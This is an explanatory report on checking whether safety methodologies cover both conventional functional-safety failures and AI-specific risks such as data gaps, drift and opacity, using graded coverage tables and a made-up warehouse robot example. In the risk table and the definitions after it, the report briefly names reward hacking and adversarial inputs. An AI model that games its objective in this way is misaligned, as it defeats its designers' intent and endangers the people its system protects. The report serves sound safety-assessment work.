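# Judging whether a safety methodology covers both functional safety and AI-specific risks

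## What must a safety methodology cover when a system contains AI?

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly, including when something in them breaks. These systems include the light curtain that stops a press, the relay that cuts the motor's power and the software that decides when to do so. AI-specific risks come from the trained model, a program whose behaviour is set by fitting numerical parameters to data. The model can cause an accident even when every chip and line of code works as built, because the data lacked some situation or the world has changed since training.

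A safety methodology is any standard, hazard-analysis method, safety-case method or legal scheme that sets out how developers identify risk, reduce it and show that they have it under control. The older methodologies were developed for relays and hand-written software, while some newer ones cover little besides machine learning. A robot, car or medical device that contains a trained model carries risks from both conventional components and machine learning, so its developers need to know what a given methodology leaves out.

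### Harm, hazard and cause

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard for all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints the definitions. It is the identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about.

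For example, a mobile robot might carry pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The hazard is the heavy moving machine, and the harm is a crushed foot or worse. The robot has a safety function that stops it when someone comes too close. A safety function is meant to bring a machine to a safe state, or keep it there, with regard to a specific hazardous event.

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear. For example, a relay contact may weld shut, so that the motor keeps its power after the stop command. Nobody can predict exactly when this will happen, but records of many relays allow an estimate of the rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake. For example, if the designer worked out the stopping distance for a dry floor, every robot of that type overruns on a wet one. Under the definition in TR 5469, only a change to the design, the manufacturing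 process, the procedures or the documentation removes a systematic failure. Fitting a new part doesn't help, because it contains the same mistake. Before programmable electronics, functional safety dealt mainly with random failures. As software took over safety functions, attention moved to systematic ones.

Each safety function is assigned an integrity level, which sets how strict its requirements are. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses ASIL A to ASIL D, plus the rating QM for risks where ordinary quality management is considered sufficient. A higher level generally means a lower permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures. It also means stricter development methods, because the standards rely on these methods to avoid design mistakes rather than trying to predict how often they occur.

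### From hazard analysis to operation

Functional-safety work begins with a hazard analysis. Developers list the sources of harm in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risk of each. They then reduce risk until it is tolerable, using three kinds of measures in order of preference: designing the danger out, adding guards and protective devices, and informing users about the remaining risk. TR 5469 places functional safety with the guards and protective devices. For the warehouse robot, a lower top speed is safe design, the automatic stop is a protective device, and a warning sign is information.

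Each protective function then gets safety requirements. An invented but typical requirement for the robot is to cut drive power within 200 milliseconds when a person is within two metres, at SIL 2. Designers divide this among the sensor, controller, software and brake, and record which requirement each part of the design serves. Verification uses these records to check the design against its requirements. Testers put a dummy at two metres and time the stop, reviewers check the code against its specification, and analysts add up component failure rates to see whether the hardware meets its target. In operation, staff maintain the equipment, test it periodically and record incidents. For any modification, developers return to the earliest step it affects.

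Every step in the sequence depends on written requirements. An auditor can trace a hazard to the requirement that controls it, or trace a line of code to the reason it exists.

### Why a trained model strains the sequence

A camera and a neural network that recognises people could replace the robot's laser scanner. An emergency stop halts the robot, whereas a robot that perceives its situation could steer round the person and keep working. Adler and Klaes make this comparison in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) and also hold that the SIL concept is generally not sufficient for AI-based safety functions.

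A requirement such as "stop for people" is easy to write down, but it is hard to specify what a person looks like in pixels, in every posture, garment and light. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that engineers use deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) because it copes with problems that nobody can fully specify. This leaves a gap between what the developers intend and what they have specified. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, attribute the gap partly to the parameters, which determine the network's behaviour although no developer chose them, and partly to the surroundings, which are so complex that how much detail to describe them in is still a research question. Traceability therefore stops at the trained parameters,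 and an auditor cannot establish which requirement any one of them serves.

Existing functional-safety methods still apply to parts of an AI system. TR 5469 separates a model's parameters from the software that executes them, and existing methods still suit the libraries, the compilers and the machine code. They also suit a simple model, such as a linear function whose parameters an engineer sets by hand and a colleague can review. They are harder to apply to large networks, whose parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify. Willers and colleagues add that established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which reasons backwards from an accident to the combinations of events behind it, no longer work well when no one can derive a causal relation between a network's input and its output.

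Verification is also harder because data can only sample the world. A test score predicts performance in the field only if the training data, test data and operational data are independent draws from the same distribution. A test fleet would have to drive an impossible number of hours to encounter rare but dangerous situations by chance, but adding them deliberately changes the distribution, so the score may no longer estimate field performance. Willers and colleagues explain that a separate test set of rare cases helps less than one would hope, because a network processes pixel values and a scene that seems rare to a human may not be rare for the network.

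Two networks can do equally well on their loss functions (the quantity that training minimises) and still have completely different weaknesses, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023). Programmers write conventional software to a specification, and other people can read the code as well as test it. With a trained network, nearly all the evidence that it works as intended has to come from tests.

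Validation can also go out of date. When electric scooters arrived on the streets, many detection datasets contained none, and a network trained on such data would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a general model to a particular task, changes the parameters and makes every earlier proof or validation obsolete. A developer who buys a validated general-purpose model and fine-tunes it therefore cannot rely on the original validation. Models that keep learning in operation are even harder to validate, because their behaviour drifts away from what the testers approved.

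### Functional insufficiency and SOTIF

Suppose the camera network misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, even though the lens is clean, the processor computes correctly and the software runs the network exactly as trained. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the usual definitions, in which a fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, and an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or specified one. The missed detection is therefore an error that no fault caused.

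A functional insufficiency is a specification or performance that is inadequate for some situation and can lead to harm even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this problem. Its title is *Safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO 26262 covers vehicle electronics that malfunction, while SOTIF concerns whether electronics that are working perform well enough to be safe.

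The standard includes a model of how an accident develops, which Abrecht and colleagues apply to neural networks. A functional insufficiency lies dormant until a triggering condition activates it. The network's output is then wrong or inadequate, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. One of their examples is a road sign that orders drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The gap in the data is the origin, the appearance of the sign is the trigger, the misreading is the inadequate output, and the vehicle driving on is the hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the vehicle still stops and nobody notices the error. The number of model errors is therefore a poor measure of the number of dangerous events.

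SOTIF also covers hazards that do not involve AI. A camera that can be blinded by low sun is insufficient whether or not a neural network processes its images, and any automated vehicle will meet scenarios that its developers did not anticipate. ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new scenarios.

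Specialists disagree about how to classify a trained model's errors. Willers and Abrecht, with their colleagues, classify them under SOTIF. Schnitzer and colleagues, in the *Landscape* paper, describe AI as a new source of systematic failures, and TR 5469 likewise extends the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures. Both views are defensible because a failure includes any operation "other than as required", so the classification depends on how the requirement is written. If the requirement is to "detect every person within two metres", the missed worker is a failure with a repeatable cause. But a network required to "detect 99.9 per cent of the people in the test set" can meet that requirement and the worker is still hurt. Adler and Klaes warn of this second situation, in which a safety function acts as specified but is still unsafe in an unforeseen edge case. When judging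 a methodology, the label matters less than whether the methodology obliges developers to look for the missing data, which it does not do if it recognises only departures from a written requirement.

### The published lists of AI causes

To check a methodology, one needs a list of causes to compare it with. IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it supply the material for hardware and conventional software. Several groups have drawn up lists for AI, and three of these lists are influential or official enough to use for this purpose.

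Willers and colleagues, four engineers at Bosch, named nine "safety concerns" for neural networks that interpret sensor data in cars. They reasoned from how supervised learning works. A network estimates an unknown distribution from a finite set of labelled examples and errs wherever the estimate is poor, so one group of concerns comes from the ways an estimate can be poor. Other concerns arise because networks are opaque, which makes their safety hard to assess even where they perform well.

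*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 AI hazards drawn from the literature on several sectors, tasks and disciplines, including ethics and security. It classifies each hazard by stage in the system's life, level (the software or the whole application) and mode. By mode, eleven are technical, such as overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Ten are procedural, such as poor documentation, and three are socio-technical and call for human judgement about values. The list leans towards neural networks because Schnitzer and colleagues consolidated it around one industrial project, a network that detects a dangerous kind of ground fault in power grids.

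The properties and risk factors in TR 5469 also come from a literature review, but they have the backing of the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, which prepared the report in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. The headings are broad, but the contents page of Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), another identical edition, lists the finer divisions.

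| Cause, in plain words | Willers and colleagues | Schnitzer and colleagues | TR 5469, risk-factor headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that miss part of the world | Data distribution a poor approximation of the real world | Insufficient data representation; inadequate specification of the operating domain | Complexity of the environment and vague specifications |
| Rare situations | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unreliability in corner cases | No separate heading |
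| Wrong labels | Dependence on labelling quality | Incorrect data labels | No separate heading |
| Test data too close to training data | Inadequate separation of the two | Inappropriate data splitting | No separate heading |
| Change after release | Distributional shift over time | Data drift; concept drift | Data drift; concept drift |
| Oversensitivity to small or hostile changes in input | Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs |
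| Misleading confidence values | Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty concerns | No separate heading |
| Opacity | Incomprehensible behaviour | Lack of explainability; inappropriate transparency to end users | Degree of transparency and explainability |
| Measures of performance that ignore safety | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | No separate heading |
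| Too much automation for the task | None | Inappropriate degree of automation | Level of automation and control |
| Unsuitable computing hardware | None | Missing requirements for the hardware | AI hardware issues |
| Learning by trial in the field | None | None | Reward hacking; safe exploration |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | None | Discriminative data bias; harm to users' data privacy | No separate heading |

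Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when the warehouse gets new lighting. Concept drift is a change in what an input means, such as when the yellow floor line that used to mark the walkway now marks the robot lane. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a learning system's objective without achieving what the designers wanted. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing an accident.

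The lists agree most closely on unrepresentative data, change after release, brittleness and opacity, and a methodology that covers none of these four is clearly incomplete. The lists differ mostly because their scopes differ. Willers and colleagues considered a perception component in a car, so they did not address how much to automate. Trial-and-error learning appears only in TR 5469, which covers AI in general.

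The entries also differ in kind, which matters when one uses them as a checklist. Some cause errors, as missing training data does, while others make errors harder to assess. Opacity, for example, keeps engineers from finding out why a network errs. Poor metrics can make a network look either less safe or safer than it is. If a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour misses a pedestrian 500 metres away, it is in no danger of hitting him, yet an ordinary detection score counts the miss as heavily as one directly in front of the bumper. An average over many easy cases, on the other hand, can hide failures on the hard ones. A methodology has to require both control of the causes of errors and credible evidence despite the obstacles that hide them, so a requirement for explainability does not make up for a missing requirement on data.

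### Why no list can be shown to be complete

The list by Willers and colleagues grew from nine concerns to fourteen when Abrecht and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original authors, revised it using comments from safety and driving experts. Six concerns carried over unchanged. Three became broader, and one of these, on data distribution, was split into four: the operating domain is hard to specify, the data don't cover it well enough, the data are biased, and they may come from different sensors or places than the ones in use. Two concerns were new. One covers choices in building the model, such as the loss function, which Willers and colleagues had treated as part of a black box. The other covers misalignment between what developers intend, what they specify and what training produces.

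A longer list is thus partly a finer division of the same material, so the totals of nine, fourteen and 24 are a poor guide to which list covers the most. But the two additions are new, and anyone who had certified a methodology as complete against the 2020 list would have missed them.

Schnitzer and colleagues call their list initial and plan to extend it, and the later *Landscape* paper also leaves its list of concerns open to additions. One candidate is the loss of earlier validation through fine-tuning, which Ullrich and colleagues describe but which has no entry of its own among the 24 or the nine. Abrecht and colleagues cover only supervised networks without feedback loops, and they note that end-to-end driving systems, where learning extends from the sensors to the steering, raise further challenges.

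A more basic reason is that a literature review can collect only the causes somebody has noticed and written up, and reasoning from the mathematics of learning yields only what follows from its starting assumptions. No independent inventory of AI causes exists to check the result against. A list of random hardware failures is easier to check, because a component can break in a finite number of ways and there are decades of field records to consult.

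Using a list adds a risk of its own, because developers leave out some entries for each product and may leave out one that matters. In the power-grid project, the developers dismissed discriminatory bias because the network's only inputs are voltages and currents, which is a very good reason. They also excluded deliberately deceptive inputs because an attacker would need extreme effort to create and insert them. That judgement can go out of date if attackers become more capable, even if the network stays the same. Schnitzer and colleagues require a documented reason for every exclusion, so a later reviewer can at least find the reasons that no longer hold.

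The lists are still useful. Safety engineers have long started from incomplete lists. For example, a preliminary hazard analysis begins with one, and the European machinery directive lists hazards in an annex. If a methodology fails to address an entry on the list, that is a real finding. Addressing every entry is weaker evidence that the methodology is complete, since the list and the methodology may both omit the same cause. The *Landscape* paper also states that dealing with all the concerns gives no estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm.

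### New causes of familiar hazards

*AI Hazard Management* calls its 24 entries "AI hazards", but defines them as root causes of a system's inability to do what its developers intend. In IEC 61508's terminology, most of them are causes, not hazards.

In the warehouse example, the hazard is a heavy moving robot. It could injure someone because of a welded relay, a stopping distance calculated for a dry floor, or a training set without crouching people. The third cause is new, but it leads to the same harm from the same machine. By this test, 22 of the 24 entries are new causes of old hazards. They describe ways an output can be wrong or late, or ways people can misuse it or fail to notice that it is wrong. A company that adds a trained model to an existing machine can therefore keep most of its hazard list, but it has to redo the search for causes of each hazard and the evidence that it controls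 those causes.

A methodology should require a fresh hazard analysis whenever a machine's function changes, because AI lets machines do things they never did before, and new behaviour brings new hazards. A robot that steers round a person may steer into somebody else, which could not happen with an emergency stop. But this hazard comes from the evasive manoeuvre, and it would exist even if a programmer had written the manoeuvre by hand. People's reactions to AI can also cause old hazards in new ways. TR 5469 describes a driver who risks skidding on black ice because he cannot see why his automated car is going so slowly and takes over, unaware of the ice.

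The real exceptions are harms outside the functional-safety definition. A program that screens job applications and marks women down causes no physical injury or property damage. A company that trains a model on personal records without a right to them may do harm before any product exists. Functional safety does not address either case, however well it is applied, because its initial hazard analysis covers only injury and damage. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly note that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, do not fully cover legal, economic or reputational risks.

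Discrimination can also be both a functional safety problem and an AI-specific risk. *AI Hazard Management* cites evidence that standard detection models recognise light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. Unbalanced training data can therefore cause a familiar hazard, a car that fails to brake, which functional safety should address. Functional safety is less suited to addressing the unfairness. A car could meet its overall collision target while most of the remaining risk fell on one group of people. Detecting this requires measuring performance for each group, as Abrecht and colleagues recommend. Someone must also decide whether the difference matters when the overall risk is acceptable, and a methodology that fully covers physical harm may still not assign that decision to anyone.

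### What coverage means

A methodology's coverage is the extent to which it requires developers to find each relevant cause, control it and produce evidence that they have done so. Engineers also use the word coverage for several measurements that describe a product rather than a methodology. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous hardware failures that built-in self-tests detect. Test coverage is the share of the code or requirements that a set of tests exercises. Data coverage is the degree to which a dataset represents the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work.

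A system can have one kind of coverage and lack another. A robot controller can have 99 per cent diagnostic coverage and tests that run every line of its code, and comply with a methodology that contains no requirement on training data. A careless team may also collect a bad dataset under a methodology with thorough data requirements, in which case the fault lies with the team. No methodology can make data coverage complete, because a finite sample will always leave out part of an open world. But a methodology can require developers to look for the gap, reduce it, and argue why the risk from the part they have not seen is small enough to accept.

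## How is coverage mapped and graded?

An assessor can map what a methodology covers in a coverage table, with a row for each cause of harm and columns for what the methodology requires developers to do about it. The format is familiar in functional safety because the annexes of IEC 61508 list recommended actions in tables. Schnitzer and colleagues use a similar table of AI safety concerns to collect evidence about a single product, and have applied it to a driverless train. To judge a methodology, an assessor instead fills in the columns from the methodology's text.

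### The procedure

1. Fix the system and the harms in scope. Write down what the system does, where it works, who could be hurt, and which documents make up the methodology, with their editions. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, give similar advice for cybersecurity. People there often map one document onto another without recording the purpose or scope, and later readers have to guess what the mapping means.

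2. List the causes from both sides, conventional components and machine learning. Each row should be narrow enough to test. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that measuring the robustness of an AI system in general is impractical, whereas engineers can measure it against a specific condition such as fog. Fog matters to a train but rarely to a vehicle inside a factory, so the assessor has to adapt any general list to the system at hand.

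3. Add rows where the two sides interact. Follow each connection between the model and the conventional parts, such as the camera, the memory and the stop logic, and ask what a fault on one side does to the other. It helps to note whether a row concerns the whole system, a learned component or a traditional one, a distinction that Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use because the right performance measure depends on it. A detection rate describes the model, while stopping short of a dummy is a test of the whole vehicle.

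4. Link each row to a requirement, a lifecycle stage, a responsible party, an acceptance criterion and evidence. The stage matters because a test before release cannot detect drift that begins a year later. The responsible party matters because the work usually involves several companies. The CASS Scheme Association's *The CASS Guide* (2023), a manual for functional-safety assessors, notes that one organisation is rarely responsible for every phase under IEC 61508. The criterion may be a number or a decision by qualified people. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest approval by a set number of independent experts.

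5. Trace back from each requirement to a cause. Scarfone and colleagues recommend checking a mapping in the opposite direction because this sometimes turns up relationships that the mapper missed. A requirement that matches no row may point to a cause missing from the list. It may also be a general duty that addresses no cause in particular. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, discussed below, found that all 18 requirements in the EU AI Act's article on risk management set up an organisation's process. An assessor who credited a general duty of this kind to every row would make every cause look covered.

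6. Record exclusions and assumptions. As in the power-grid project, the engineers working on the train excluded deliberate attacks. They kept the row in the table and required a team with safety, AI and railway expertise to approve the argument for the exclusion. Assumptions need the same treatment. If the assessor assumes that only trained staff walk in the aisles, the record should say so, because the assumption fails on the day visitors come.

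Step 4 requires some care because a requirement can relate to a cause in several ways. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish between one possible way to achieve a goal, an integral part of achieving it, and something that merely has to come first. For example, if the training data contains wrong labels, checking a sample of labels addresses the problem directly. Recording which version of the dataset the team used has to come first, since nobody can correct labels in a dataset they cannot identify, but the record does not correct any of them. The two requirements look equally good in a table that contains only clause numbers, so the assessor should write a short reason beside each link.

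### The four grades

Once the links are in place, the assessor gives each row a grade from 0 to 3. With wrong labels as the example, the grades work like this:

- Grade 0, not named: the methodology contains nothing about labels.
- Grade 1, named: it mentions that wrong labels can degrade a model, but requires no action.
- Grade 2, activity required: developers must check a sample of the labels.
- Grade 3, activity required with an acceptance criterion and evidence: developers must check a sample, correct the dataset if the share of wrong labels exceeds a stated limit, and keep the inspection report.

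Only an activity directed at the cause counts towards grade 2. A requirement to "test the system" doesn't earn a grade for wrong labels, because the test images may have the same wrong labels as the training images, and the model would then pass.

A methodology can earn grade 3 without setting the limit itself if it requires developers to set one in advance and justify it. Schnitzer and colleagues leave their thresholds open because no single value suits every use, and they want safety, AI and domain experts to choose the values together. But a team under pressure can choose a limit its model is sure to meet. Grade 3 therefore means that the methodology requires a criterion, and the assessor still has to judge separately whether anything prevents a lax one.

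The grade can also depend on the integrity level. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for software assessors, quotes an informal scale of rigour from the standard. (A TOE, or target of evaluation, is an item on the assessor's checklist.) R1 techniques have no or limited objective acceptance criteria, such as black-box tests that rely on judgement. R2 techniques have objective criteria that can give high confidence, and R3 techniques rely on systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The standard suggests at least R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and at least R2, where available, for SIL 3. The same software row could therefore get grade 2 at SIL 1 and grade 3 at SIL 3, so the assessor has to state which integrity level the grades apply to.

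### An invented example: the warehouse vehicle

The vehicle, methodology and figures in this example are invented. A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse and stops when a camera model detects a person in its path. The harm in scope is injury to people on foot. Machine-safety specialists wrote the methodology and later added a short chapter on AI.

| Cause | What the methodology requires | Stage | Responsible | Acceptance criterion and evidence | Grade |
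|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classical rows* | | | | | |
| Relay contact welds shut | A second relay in series | Hardware design | Hardware team | Motor loses power with either contact welded; bench test report | 3 |
| Brake wears out | Regular brake tests | Operation | Warehouse operator | Vehicle stops within the specified distance; monthly record | 3 |
| Camera stops sending images | Monitoring of the image stream | Hardware design | Hardware team | Vehicle stops if images cease; fault test report | 3 |
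| Memory fault alters the program | Repeated checks of program memory | Software design | Software team | Checks find every fault inserted on purpose; test log | 3 |
| Stopping distance calculated for a dry floor | Review of floor conditions | Specification | Safety engineer | Vehicle stops in time on every listed floor; track report | 3 |
| Programming mistake in the stop logic | Code review and tests | Software design | Software team | Tests run every branch and all pass; test report | 3 |
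| *AI rows* | | | | | |
| Wrong labels | Check of a sample of labels | Data preparation | Data team | Share of wrong labels below a set limit; inspection report | 3 |
| No crouching people in the training data | A remark that data should be representative | None | None | None | 1 |
| Slight changes in an image hide a person | A remark that models can be brittle | None | None | None | 1 |
| New lighting after release | A remark that performance can decline | None | None | None | 1 |
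| Test images too similar to training images | Nothing | None | None | None | 0 |
| Misleading confidence values | Nothing | None | None | None | 0 |

The only AI row with grade 3 is also the one most like conventional quality inspection. Checking a sample of labels is much like checking a sample of bolts, so the specialists could adapt a procedure they already had. They had no similar procedure to adapt for the other five rows. Their chapter mentions three of the causes in those rows, and a reader who skimmed it would think the methodology deals with data, robustness and drift.

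### Why one percentage misleads

The methodology names 10 of the 12 causes (83 per cent). It reaches grade 3 on 7 of the 12 (58 per cent), but on only 1 of the 6 AI causes (17 per cent). All three figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the first alone.

In the 83 per cent figure, a remark about drift counts as much as a tested second relay. The 58 per cent figure corrects this, but it combines a side where everything is in order with one where almost nothing is. A buyer might wrongly read it as moderate coverage on both sides.

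Averaging the grades is even more misleading. The twelve grades add up to 24, so the mean is 2, the grade for "activity required", but no row has that grade. The grades are also ranks, so the step from 0 to 1 may not be equal to the step from 2 to 3.

The overall percentage also depends on how finely the assessor divides the rows. Suppose the assessor splits each classical row into three, replacing the relay row, for example, with separate rows for welding, corrosion and a broken coil. If all 18 classical rows earn grade 3, the methodology now reaches grade 3 on 19 of 24 rows, or 79 per cent, even though its text is unchanged and its coverage of AI risks is as weak as before.

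Good coverage of one cause of harm doesn't compensate for poor coverage of another. The vehicle stops for a person only if the model detects them, the stop logic reacts, the relays open and the brake holds. If the model misses a crouching worker, no stop command reaches the relays, and the vehicle won't stop however well the relays did in testing.

The 17 per cent figure also has limits, because the AI rows aren't equally important. Misleading confidence values may hardly matter if the stop logic never uses them, while missing data on crouching people could matter a lot where workers bend down to pick up goods. An assessor should report the two sides separately and list every row below grade 3. The list is the most useful part, because a manufacturer who still wants to use this methodology can see from it which five causes need measures from elsewhere.

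### Causes that fall between two teams

The table still lacks rows for causes that involve both sides. Two examples show how both teams can miss such a cause even when each does its job properly.

The hardware and AI teams may both overlook memory faults that corrupt the model's weights (its trained parameters). The effect of a fault depends on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit number format, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if its highest exponent bit flips, but changes by less than a ten-millionth if its lowest bit flips. The hardware team can estimate how often bits flip, but without the AI team it cannot tell which flips would make the model miss a person. It may regard the weights as the AI team's data and check only the program. The AI team trains and tests the model on office computers with sound memory, and may assume that the vehicle preserves the weights.

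Existing functional-safety practice comes close to covering this row. The software assessment form published by CASS (2024) includes memory checks and protection of "operational parameters" against corruption. The 61508 Association describes devices with user settings and calibration data, so assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a neural network's weights count as operational parameters. In its guide, the Association also expects developers to go through the hardware failure analysis and ask how the software will defend against each failure. A team could extend that exercise to the model. One defence is a checksum, a number computed from the stored weights that will almost certainly change if any of them does. But someone has to require the checksum, decide how often the controller recalculates it, and make the vehicle stop when the result is wrong.

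The other row covers a dirty lens, which produces images unlike the training data. The camera has power and delivers pictures on time, so it passes the hardware team's monitoring. The AI team collected its training images through clean lenses and may consider dirt a maintenance problem. For the driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues list dust, droplets and lens defects among the conditions the model must withstand. They propose altering real images to simulate each condition and setting a minimum performance for the model under it, though the team must also justify why the altered images are realistic enough.

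Besides testing the model on dirty images, somebody has to make sure the vehicle doesn't drive with a dirtier lens than the tests covered. Suppose the AI team shows that the model works with up to 10 per cent of the lens covered, while the hardware team installs a dirt sensor that stops the vehicle at 30 per cent. Both teams meet their own criteria, but between 10 and 30 per cent the vehicle keeps driving with a model that nobody has tested under those conditions. The row needs a shared criterion that sets the sensor's limit no higher than the level of dirt in the tests, and one person responsible for keeping the two figures consistent.

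The invented methodology requires checks of program memory but doesn't mention the weights, so the first interaction row gets grade 0. If its maintenance chapter mentions dirty lenses but doesn't require anyone to clean them, the second row gets grade 1. An assessor might give the first row a 3 by mistake because a very similar classical row has a 3. This is less likely if the assessor writes out the full cause, from the fault to the missed person.

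### How functional-safety assessors itemise their work

Assessors who certify conventional safety systems already work through itemised tables. In Britain, the CASS scheme (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) began with government funding soon after the first edition of IEC 61508 was published in 1998. Volunteers now maintain it, and The 61508 Association's *Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems* describes its templates as free and open to all. Developers can use them to prepare evidence or support their own declaration of conformity, and certification bodies can use them for formal assessments.

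Each template divides a standard into targets of evaluation. According to the CASS Scheme Association, each target covers a discrete subject and refers to all the relevant clauses, wherever they appear in the standard. The software template has 46 targets, numbered 0 to 45. Its columns list each target, its purpose and the checks to make, the relevant clauses, the developer's supporting documents and the assessor's comments. An assessor who finds that the requirements are met must record which section of which document shows this.

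For the traceability target, the assessor confirms that each software safety requirement has its own identifier and a link to a system requirement. The assessor also looks for signs of trouble, such as a requirement that has been rewritten many times. For the requirements specification, the assessor examines a sample of the difficult parts, with attention to timing, interfaces, complex logic and recent changes, and enlarges the sample when problems appear.

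Assessors may enter "Not applicable" for targets outside an organisation's responsibilities. Target 0 records the status of the other parts of IEC 61508 so that these entries don't hide gaps. The 61508 Association's guide forbids a certificate until all relevant parts conform, but it always allows a report that shows which parts do not conform or remain unassessed. The same rule would suit a coverage table whose AI rows are still open, because a partial result is useful if readers don't mistake it for a complete one.

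The template starts from the clauses of a standard and links them to evidence about a product or an organisation. If the standard doesn't address a cause, the template has no entry for it, and an assessor can complete every line without noticing the gap. For example, the groups in the software template run from requirements through design to modification and verification, and none is devoted to training data. A coverage table can reveal what the standard leaves out because it starts from the causes. An assessor of an AI system needs the coverage table to find missing requirements and the template to check whether developers have met the existing ones.

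### What a second assessor adds

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be independent of the people whose work they assess, and the degree of independence rises with the integrity level. For software, the standard highly recommends at least an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 the choice is between an independent person and an independent department, and at SIL 3 it is between an independent department and an independent organisation. Novel technology, a complex design and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour the more independent option. A company putting its first camera model into a SIL 2 function therefore has good reason to choose an independent department.

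This kind of independence protects against pressure and loyalty but does little against honest misreadings. A second assessor can help catch those by grading the same rows from the same text without seeing the first set of grades. The two assessors then compare their grades. They might disagree about a sentence such as "developers shall ensure that data are sufficiently representative". One sees an activity and awards grade 2, while the other sees only a desired property, with nothing specific for anyone to do, and awards grade 1. Their disagreement shows that the sentence is ambiguous, which neither would have noticed alone.

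Published figures on how often reviewers agree on targets of evaluation are hard to find, but researchers have measured agreement on related tasks. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, write that hazard analysis has problems with validity and reliability across several industries, which is a reason for caution. Training and clear rules seem to help. For *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with automotive hazard analysis, two functional-safety engineers practised on the definitions and borderline cases, then reviewed each sample independently. They agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Agreement was probably easier to reach than on a blank coverage table, because the samples came from analyses that certified engineers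 had already carried out and checked.

Two other studies used scales like the four grades. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of 30 cases and came within one level of each other in 96.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large differences. The assessors differed mainly where documents described a control but provided nothing separate to inspect, such as an automatic check that blocks unsafe code. Assessors grading a coverage table face the same difficulty when deciding whether a methodology only names a cause or also requires action on it.

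*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is closer in purpose, because its annotators graded how well reports on AI models covered various social impacts. Two people independently graded each of 390 items. Their grades matched exactly on 85.4 per cent of the items and were within one point of each other on 96.2 per cent. Only two items differed by the maximum of three points.

Two assessors whose grades are within one level of each other can still disagree on whether a row is covered. If they agreed exactly on 60 per cent of the warehouse table's twelve rows, they would differ on about five rows, or about two if they agreed on 85 per cent. Because only six rows concern AI, one changed grade can move the AI result from 17 per cent to 33 per cent, or to zero.

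The disagreements are also likely to concern AI-specific risks. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently classified 87 requirements that the EU AI Act places on high-risk systems. They agreed most about which requirements concern documentation and least about which address AI-specific sources of risk, where the classification takes more expert judgement. Pairing a functional-safety engineer with a machine-learning engineer should help, although they may disagree more at first than two people with the same training.

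Scarfone and colleagues advise having other experts review a representative sample before the main work, to reduce individual bias and inconsistent mapping. For a coverage table, that sample should include some AI rows and at least one interaction row, because assessors would learn little about the harder cases from a trial on relays and brakes. If assessors still disagree after discussion, they can take the lower grade, as those in the security study did. They should still record both grades and the disputed wording, since developers who follow the methodology may well read it in the same two ways.

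## How far do general functional-safety standards reach over AI?

IEC 61508 is the obvious standard to check first in a coverage table, because the functional-safety standards for cars, railways and machinery build on it. The second edition, from 2010, is the one in use. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware and Part 3 covers software. A trained model runs as software, so how the standard treats it depends mostly on Part 3.

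### How IEC 61508 selects software techniques

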